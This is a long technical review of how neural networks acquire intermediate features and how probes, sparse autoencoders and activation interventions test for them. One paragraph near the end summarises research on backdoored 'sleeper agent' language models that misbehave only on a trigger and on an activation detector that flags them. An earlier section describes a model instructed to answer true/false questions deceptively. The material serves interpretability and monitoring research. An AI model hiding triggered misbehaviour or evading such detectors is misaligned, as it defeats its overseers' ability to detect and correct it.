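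With a suitable learning rate, every design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs, though the transformer and the narrowest networks needed batches of at least 16 examples. In most designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, with a small constant $\alpha$ that depended on the architecture. The exponent was larger on larger problems, so it isn't safe to extrapolate the measured scaling.

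The network appears to make gradual progress toward the right inputs before its error falls, rather than finding them by random search. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and the largest movement grew steadily while the error was still flat. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of their million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which random examples the network received.

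An idealised network that they analyse shows why steady growth can stay invisible. It divides the inputs into $k$ groups, each with one relevant input, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights get none on average. If all weights start at 1 and $k=3$, each relevant weight follows

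$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

With 100 inputs in each group, the relevant weight has to outweigh 99 irrelevant ones. At $t=0.5$ the relevant weight has doubled, but accuracy is only about 50.2%. At $t=0.9$ the weight is 10 and accuracy is about 66%, and by $t=0.97$ accuracy exceeds 99%. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups grow, the share of training time such a network spends with error above 49% approaches 100%. They also have a proof for ordinary two-layer networks, but it only applies with special starting weights and batches of more than $n^k$ examples. In their experiments, training often succeeded with much smaller batches, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

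The training data contain the information needed. There are 27,405 ways to choose four inputs from 30, and each wrong choice has an even chance of agreeing with a random example, so 25 examples would almost always rule out every wrong choice. For parity without noise, a standard method for solving linear equations finds the answer quickly. Gradient descent needs many more examples, and making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain size.

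The difficulty also depends on the inputs being balanced. Suppose they are still independent but average 0.5 instead of 0. For $y=x_1x_2x_3$, the covariance of $x_1$ with the answer is then $0.5^2-0.5^4 \approx 0.19$, while an irrelevant input still has zero covariance, so each relevant input can be detected individually. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parity efficiently when the input distribution is favourable. Natural data are rarely perfectly balanced, so the learning times predicted for balanced inputs don't carry over directly to language or images.

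### The Pentomino task

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) built an image task with the same basic problem. Each image is a 64 by 64 grid of black or white pixels containing three small shapes. Each shape belongs to one of ten categories and has one of four rotations and one of two sizes. The answer is 1 if all three shapes belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. The natural intermediate features are the shapes' categories, but knowing one shape's category doesn't help predict whether all three match.

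Once a network has those categories, the rest is easy. When Gülçehre and Bengio supplied them directly as inputs, a network with one hidden layer learned the task perfectly within a few passes through the data. They then designed a network in two parts for the images. The lower part applies the same small network to each of 64 blocks of the image and produces 11 numbers per block, enough for ten shapes and "empty". The upper part reads all these numbers and gives the answer. In one version, the researchers first trained the lower part to name the shape in each block. In the other, both parts learned together from the final answer alone. The error rates on new images were:

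| Network | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Two-part network, final answers only | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network, shape labels as well | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The two ordinary networks did no better than guessing. The two-part network improved a good deal without shape labels, and a larger version reached 6.7% error. But the two-part design already reflected knowledge of the task, since it divided the image into exactly the blocks where the shapes appear.

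Gülçehre and Bengio also trained the two-part network with shape labels for only one pass through 40,000 images, then continued with final answers alone. Its error on new images was still 39% after the first pass but fell to zero by the eighteenth pass without shape labels. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, and final answers were enough for the network to learn the rest from a good starting point. The same network did worse on the same images when it started from random weights.

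Gülçehre and Bengio asked whether a network without hints might succeed with more training or a different set-up. Ramapuram and Webb (2018) showed that it could in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*. They solved the task from final answers with a small, generic, fully connected network that had 98.5% fewer parameters than the earlier model. They used techniques that had become common in the meantime: a different unit function, better-scaled starting weights, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight (Adam), and batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Their network had an error of 1% on 80,000 images. The older model also made some progress when they trained it for over 1,000 passes. So the original result shows that the training methods of the time failed, not that the task requires labelled steps.

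Ramapuram and Webb then built a harder task, All-Pairs. In the version they used to compare models, each image has eight symbols of up to four types, and the answer is "true" if every symbol has a partner of its own type. After training on 100 million examples, ResNet-34, a widely used image network, averaged 79% accuracy. A network they designed to add up matches over the whole image reached 100% when trained only on the final answers, so a suitable architecture can replace labels for the intermediate step. But on a version with 14 symbols of up to seven types, none of the methods they tried got every image right.

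### Labels for the intermediate steps

Intermediate labels can help even when training has no difficulty in reaching zero error. Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, give a small example. Suppose that the correct rule is

$$h = \max(3x-2,\,0), \qquad y = \max(h-7,\,0)$$

and that the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, for which $y$ is always 0. A network with $h=\max(x-1,0)$ and $y=\max(3h-10,0)$ also gets all three right. On an input of 4, however, the correct answer is 3 and this network outputs 0. Labels for the hidden value would have ruled it out, because the correct values are 1, 4 and 7, where the network has 0, 1 and 2. Here training succeeds by its own measure, but the final answers don't determine which intermediate feature the network should have.

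Li and colleagues used this idea to train image networks on computer-drawn objects, with labels such as the object's orientation attached to successive hidden layers. These networks located parts of objects in real photographs better than both networks trained on the final task alone and networks that received all the same labels at the last layer.

In language models, it is easier to write the intermediate steps into the training text. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, analysed this for parity over an unknown half of $d$ bits. Their training sequences contain the bits, then the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. For 32 bits, 16 of them relevant, the model makes $8+4+2+1=15$ predictions, each depending on only two earlier values.

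During training, the model sees the correct earlier results when it predicts the next one. In use it has to rely on its own results, so an early mistake can make all the later ones wrong. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps. If each of the 15 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. They combined this bound with an existing guarantee for a simple recurrent network. The guaranteed training time grows exponentially with the number of values on which one prediction depends, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. Writing out the steps keeps that number at two however large $d$ is, whereas an answer predicted without them depends directly on $d/2$ bits.

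Learning parity with intermediate steps takes a number of updates that is polynomial in $d$. Without the steps, full gradient descent (which averages over all possible inputs at every update) needs exponentially many updates to do appreciably better than guessing. The theorem extends to any task that a computer can do in polynomial time, if the training text contains the result of every elementary operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks cannot be learned from final answers alone by any polynomial-time algorithm.

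Wies and colleagues also tested parity on BERT-sized transformers. On 32 bits, a transformer without intermediate steps had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates, while one with the steps learned the task easily. Their proof, however, covers only a recurrent network in which training changes a single weight matrix. The lower bound for parity applies to full gradient descent, and earlier work had shown that updates from random examples can learn parity if the starting weights are specially constructed. Learning with intermediate steps also requires a number of intermediate labels proportional to $d$, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number would give a similar advantage.

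Training a language model on written steps also differs from the Pentomino experiment, where the shape labels trained a hidden layer. The language model can write each result in its output and read it back, so it may answer correctly even if it cannot compute the same steps inside its hidden layers when it has to answer immediately.

### When higher layers repair lower ones

Training from final answers can also build a series of intermediate features, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, prove that it does so under certain conditions. In their example, a simple feature $q = x_1^4+2x_2^4$ appears twice in the target:

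$$y = q + 0.1\,(q+x_3^2)^2$$

A deep network can build this in stages, by first computing $q$ and then using the result in the larger expression. But if one trains the lower layers alone, they will fit as much of the whole target as they can. They may arrive at something like

$$(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4$$

which mixes $x_3$ into a feature where it doesn't belong. If one then froze these layers and trained the next ones on top, the mistake would carry upwards. When all the layers train together, the higher layers gradually account for the last term of the target. That term disappears from the remaining error, so the lower layers no longer gain anything from imitating it, and the gradient removes $x_3$ from their feature.

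The same thing seems to happen in real image networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 80 passes, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, those features improved again. Barak and colleagues found a more extreme case with parity. A deep network trained as a whole reached nearly perfect accuracy, but training it one layer at a time could not do better than guessing.

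Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a network can learn certain deep targets in time polynomial in the number of inputs, $d$, and the required accuracy. Methods with fixed features would need time that grows faster than any polynomial as the depth increases. The conditions are strict. The units square their input, connections skip between layers, and the target is itself a network of the same form whose layers narrow quickly. The number of layers must grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is only about 2.6 for a million inputs. Training also uses a modified form of gradient descent.

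The most important condition is what Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap, meaning that each deeper layer of the target must contribute much less to the answer than the layer before it. A network with only the simple features then gets most of the answer right. They argue that image classification roughly meets this condition. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly, while increasing the depth from 7 to 8 adds less than one percentage point. Parity is the opposite case, because the features before the last one contribute nothing to the answer.

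### What final answers can teach

A failed training run doesn't show that the network is too small or that its architecture can't express the feature. Researchers can test for these limits by training the network briefly on labels for the intermediate step and then returning to final answers, as Gülçehre and Bengio did. If the network then succeeds, it could express the feature all along. If it still fails, the cause remains uncertain, because a better optimiser or more training might have worked, as later happened on their task. A flat error curve is also weak evidence of either limit unless someone has checked how the weights are changing.

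When training on final answers stalls, the leap theory suggests that it can be enough to add examples whose answers depend on only part of the calculation, which takes less work than labelling every step. For a question like "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", the added examples could ask which state a city is in. Pretraining already supplies many examples of this kind, but few for steps that people rarely write down, such as the running parity of an arbitrary set of bits. Whether fine-tuning can add a missing step therefore depends on both what the base model already encodes and how much signal the new answers carry.

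## What can probes and interventions show about a feature?

Researchers can't tell which features a model encodes from its answers alone, so they fit probes to its activations to test whether a feature is decodable, and they change the activations to test whether the model uses the feature. Both kinds of experiment can mislead, so doing them well depends mostly on the checks that go with them.

### Training a linear probe

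In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because one can place many of them in a network to take readings without affecting it.

To probe a language model for "Texas", one would collect a few thousand sentences that mention American cities and run them through the model. For each sentence, one saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token position, and labels it with the state that contains the city. The model's parameters stay frozen. The probe is a separate linear classifier,

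$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

where $W$ has one row for each of the fifty states, $b$ has one number for each, and the softmax turns the fifty scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, so as to lower the average of $-\log \hat p_z$, where $\hat p_z$ is the probability given to the correct state. This error has no local minima in which training could get stuck. A failed probe, unlike a failed training run of the whole network, can't be blamed on an unlucky start.

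If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 204,850 adjustable parameters, which is enough to memorise a few thousand examples. Only its accuracy on examples outside the training set is therefore meaningful. Even then, if sentences about Dallas appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can learn a label for Dallas without finding anything that Dallas and Houston share. A better test uses cities that are absent from the training set.

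Alain and Bengio trained probes on image classifiers to predict the same classes that the networks themselves had to predict. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on new images was 99% at the input, 76% after the seventh block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Later layers add no information, so the error falls because they make the existing information easier for the probe to read. Alain and Bengio used probes to follow training and to diagnose faulty networks. They also noted that one could fit probes to other labels, and doing so turned the method into a test for intermediate features.

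### When a probe finds too much

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

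| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equal on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise most of a random list, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe on both tasks.

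Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but object to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe therefore does best by purely memorising the tags, and the task doesn't resemble language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises then needs many bits even if it is accurate, and the researcher doesn't have to tune its size by hand.

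A control has to match the shortcut a probe might use, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

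Even a probe that has memorized nothing may be detecting a different property from the one it was trained to predict. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may be identifying the word itself. Similarly, a probe for "Texas" might respond to a region or climate shared by most of the Texan cities in its data.

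Shen and colleagues control for this by reversing the probe. They predict the activations from a list of known properties, leave out one group, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If leaving out grammar makes no difference while word identity stays on the list, grammar adds nothing of its own. In text and speech models, they found that syntax and word identity each made a separate contribution. Their method also puts different features on a common scale, which accuracy doesn't. A probe on the speech model wav2vec2 identified speakers 94.5% of the time and speech sounds 70.3% of the time, but that doesn't mean the speaker shapes the activations more. The method is still only observational, so it can't show which features the network uses.

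A probe may also find a feature that training did not create. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read the value of a single input from a late layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random layers scramble their input but often preserve its simple properties. Anyone who claims that training produced a feature should therefore fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random parameters.

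### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can only find features that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels, by learning to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in activation space, and $f_i$ measures how active it is on the current input. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest activities and sets the rest to zero (other versions use a penalty to keep most of them at zero). Training adjusts the dictionary to make the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small. Since only a few directions can be active at once, the error is smaller if the dictionary has directions for things that matter in some texts and are absent from most, such as a mention of Texas. Researchers or a language model then read the passages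 on which a direction is most active and describe what those passages have in common.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions show that a network has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many directions as the hidden state had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. A language model described 100 directions from each autoencoder, then had to use each description to tell tokens that had activated the direction from tokens that hadn't.

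Heap and colleagues repeated this on copies of Pythia with random parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores dropped to near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it occurred. The descriptions probably scored well because language already consists of distinct, recurring words. If a random network gives the word "Dallas" a consistent vector, an autoencoder can find a direction for it, and a language model can describe that direction correctly.

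A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy $-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A direction that responds only to "Dallas" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. The spread increased from early to late layers in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. In earlier work, the original scores had also separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and autoencoders had extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. So a direction with a clear description may well be a learned feature, but the description isn't evidence that it is.

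If labels are available, a simple probe is often as good as a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes over a wide range of classification tasks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as no consistent improvement from the autoencoders. It also cites a study in which dictionaries learned without labels gave weaker control over a model's behaviour than dictionaries built with labels. This isn't very surprising, because a probe can use any direction that separates the labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder learns its dictionary before the task is chosen. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting features nobody had thought of and for splitting a known direction into parts.

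### When a probe finds too little

A linear probe misses features that a network encodes non-linearly, as happened in one training run of the transformer that divided modulo 97. An MLP probe recovers such features but brings back the risk of memorisation, so it needs a control task.

A feature can also be linear but weakly represented. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a four-layer network on rows of 32 binary inputs to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. After training, the network got both right on all new examples, and its last layer read both from the same hidden state with a linear map. Although the network used the two features in the same way, it represented them very differently.

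To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the hidden states each feature explains. For a feature that is present in half the examples, this share is

$$R^2_z = \frac{\tfrac14\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}{\text{total variance of } h}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states with and without the feature. In a follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The distance between the two averages is thus roughly three times as large for the easy feature.

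Part of the gap between how strongly networks represent easy and hard features comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest seems to arise because the hard feature can be computed in several ways, and a network can spread it over more than one of them. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. Rarer features were also represented more weakly. The bias toward easy features isn't universal, since some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour is easier to learn.

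A well-trained linear probe would still find the hard feature here, because the network's own last layer does. Methods that treat variation as importance are more likely to miss it. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two directions of greatest variation, the examples fell into two clusters that reflected only the easy feature. Training a sparse autoencoder similarly favors features that explain more variation, since leaving out a feature that explains 5% of the variation adds only about 5% to the error. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. By a common measure of similarity, a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature.

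The probe may also be in the wrong place. A 40-layer transformer produces 480 hidden states when it reads a 12-token question, and "Texas" may be readable at "Dallas" in one layer and at the last word several layers later. Low accuracy at one hidden state doesn't show that the others lack the feature. In principle, a system could also compute with data that no simple probe can read anywhere. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this, but because it is possible, we can't conclude that a system doesn't compute with a feature just because no probe can read it.

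### Replacing, erasing and adding

To find out whether the network uses a feature, one has to change it. Suppose that a probe has found a direction $w$ for the feature. Let $h$ be the hidden state on the input that we want to alter, and $h'$ the hidden state on another input with a different value of the feature. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to compare the usual interventions. Take $w=(1,1)$, $h=(1,0)$ and $h'=(3,4)$:

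| Intervention | New hidden state | Result | Reading along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Replace everything | $h'$ | $(3,4)$ | 7 |
| Replace along $w$ only | $h+\frac{(h'-h)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$ | $(4,3)$ | 7 |
| Erase $w$ | $h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$ | $(0.5,-0.5)$ | 0 |
| Add $2w$ | $h+2w$ | $(3,2)$ | 5 |

In each case the network continues its calculation from the new hidden state, and the researcher looks at the answer.

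Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run. If copying the hidden state at "Oakland" into the question about Dallas changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", something in that hidden state affects the answer. But the copy carries everything about Oakland, so the network might be using the city rather than its state. Replacing only the part along $w$ is more precise. In the table, this gives the same reading as $h'$ but leaves the difference between the two coordinates, which $w$ ignores, at 1. If the answer now becomes "Sacramento" while questions about Dallas's own population or mayor keep their answers, the case for a separate "state" feature is much stronger. If the answer doesn't change, the network may have read the state from another token or layer, or earlier in the calculation.

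Erasing a direction tests whether the network needs it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on its word predictions. Erasing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the property along another, so they fitted a probe, erased its direction, and repeated this on what was left. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

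A drop in performance after erasure is evidence that the model uses a property only if the erasure removed that property and little else. Erasing random directions for comparison helps test this. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) erased a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on a text-only spatial task about following directions, but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Over the model's first eight layers, erasing the text-image direction hurt the spatial task 15.2 points more than the logical one, while erasing directions chosen to remove the same amount of activation produced no such difference on average.

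In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, Zhang and colleagues couldn't isolate a feature by erasing it. Probes could read spatial information from the pathway these models use to understand images, but removing the relevant directions from that pathway did broad damage instead of specifically impairing spatial tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models use the spatial information. Finding no effect would also have been ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route.

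Adding a direction to the hidden states tests whether later layers respond to it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested the easy and hard features in their network this way, taking each direction to be the difference between the average hidden states with and without the feature. Adding or subtracting enough of the easy direction flipped the easy answer on every test example and changed none of the hard answers. The hard direction needed a much smaller push and flipped only hard answers, except at extreme strengths, so the network was fully using the hard feature even though it was faint. Such results are harder to interpret in a large language model, because it may respond to a strong push along a direction it never normally relies on.

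Sutter and colleagues proved that claims about a network's use of a feature are trivial if the rules for locating the feature are unrestricted, and this applies to all these methods. Testing on held-out inputs exposes a probe that has memorised its examples, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the complicated rules in their experiments also worked on new inputs. They advise using linear rules if there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise reporting how accuracy trades off against the complexity of the rule.

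### Counting in a vision transformer

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results about the same activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, until it made no mistakes on the training or test images. The model divides an image into patches and treats each one as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the patches and supplies the answer.

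For the interventions, they used pairs of images such as one with shapes A and B and one with A alone. They copied the activation at A from the two-shape image to the same place in the one-shape image. A is there in both, so one might expect nothing to happen. But in the middle layers the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The token at A must therefore carry something about the rest of the image. They then trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens:

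| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The design partly explains the results in the final layers. The answer comes from the CLS token, so the patches cannot affect it after the last attention layer has read them. The results for the CLS token in the middle layers are more informative. The token already holds a good estimate of the count there, but Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing to it from the patches, which would undo the effect of the copy. They call this explanation preliminary.

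In the middle layers, the model seems to use information in the shape patches that the probe could not decode, although the probe and the intervention measured slightly different things. The probe was tested on the exact count out of ten, but the interventions show that the patches carried less precise information. When the source image had three shapes and the other had one, copying the shared patch raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. A probe for "more than one shape" might have done better. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, all with one model and one artificial dataset. These results still show that a researcher who probed only the final patches would have found the count where the model no longer uses it.

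### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch within a single direction. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. An existing probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the activations of layer 20 (it scored 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5). They asked which parts of the probe's direction influence the model's answer.

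A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features let them divide the direction into parts. If $w$ is the probe's direction, its reading is approximately a sum over those features:

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a tiny change in each would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of the two lists had 12 features in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Then they removed sets of 16 features from the hidden state by subtracting each $f_i d_i$, and counted how many answers flipped:

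| Features removed (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributors to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as much as removing those high on both lists, but flipped only half as many answers. It also took away more than twice as much of the activation, so a smaller removal doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False".

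The title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests a stronger result than the paper reports. Erasing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use the information the probe reads. The most effective set of 16 features also came from the probe. Tiwari and colleagues chose it by considering both how well each feature aligns with the probe's direction and how active the feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's reading, but one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. The method that failed was inspecting the probe's weights and assuming that the most prominent features are the ones that matter.

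Those weights can also depend on arbitrary choices, even when the resulting probes agree on nearly every example. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second kind of probe, logistic regression, at several strengths of the penalty that keeps its weights small. Its training accuracy was always at least 98%. But when they listed the 30 most important features with no penalty and with the strongest one, only 7% of the features on either list were on both.

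In one test with 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These flips don't show that the features control honesty. Tiwari and colleagues interpret the imbalance as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". Part of the imbalance, though, arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times, so more answers could flip in that direction. The flip rates were 12% for "True" and 4% for "False", a smaller difference than the counts suggest. When the researchers chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the size of this gap may not carry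 over to other cases.

For some purposes, such as monitoring, a probe only has to tell cases apart, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters built a detector from the average difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score above 0.99, although it was built without examples of either the trigger or the bad behaviour. The experimenters thought that the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them, so the detector's success isn't evidence that the model has a feature for danger.

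## Which intermediate features have been found in trained networks?

Researchers can test for an intermediate feature most reliably when they know its correct value for every input. For example, they know which objects appear in a labelled photograph, which discs are on a game board after twenty moves, and which state contains Dallas. Most of the best-studied cases are of this kind.

### Object detectors in networks that name scenes

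A photograph of a ski resort usually contains snow, mountains and trees, so detecting these objects would help a network identify the scene. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that units in a scene-classification network respond to particular objects, although the network was trained only with scene labels. A CNN (convolutional neural network) applies the same small filters across the whole image, and each filter counts as one unit with an activation at every position.

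At first, people had to judge what each unit responded to by looking at images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced this with a measurement. They collected images in which people had marked the regions showing 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole objects. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of positions where it was most active and compared them with the region of each concept:

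$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where either holds}}$$

They called a unit a detector if this score exceeded 0.04. That threshold is stricter than it looks, because the unit counts as active on so little of the image that high scores are often impossible. For a concept that fills 5% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on that concept can't score above 0.10.

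Zhou and colleagues also rotated the coordinates of a layer, which preserves all its information. The rotation destroyed the match between single units and concepts but did not make the layer less useful for classification. Something about training these image networks favours putting a concept in one unit. In the simplified linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, by contrast, single units have no special status.

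*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a CNN trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although "airplane" was not a training label. The labels did include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but photographs of these scenes don't always contain an aeroplane.

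On photographs from a different collection, a simple threshold on this unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. That is impressive for a concept nobody labelled, but "detector" may suggest too much. The collection has 1,000 classes, two of them aeroplanes. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, then given one photograph from each class, it would pick out on average about 1.7 of the 2 aeroplanes and 144 of the 998 other objects. The question in the title of *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) is therefore reasonable.

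To find out whether the network uses these units, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts on the training images, then measured accuracy on other images:

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
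| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. For the other scenes too, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on it, to 53.0% on average. Units that mattered for many scenes tended to match a nameable concept more closely, which fits the idea that training favours features with many uses.

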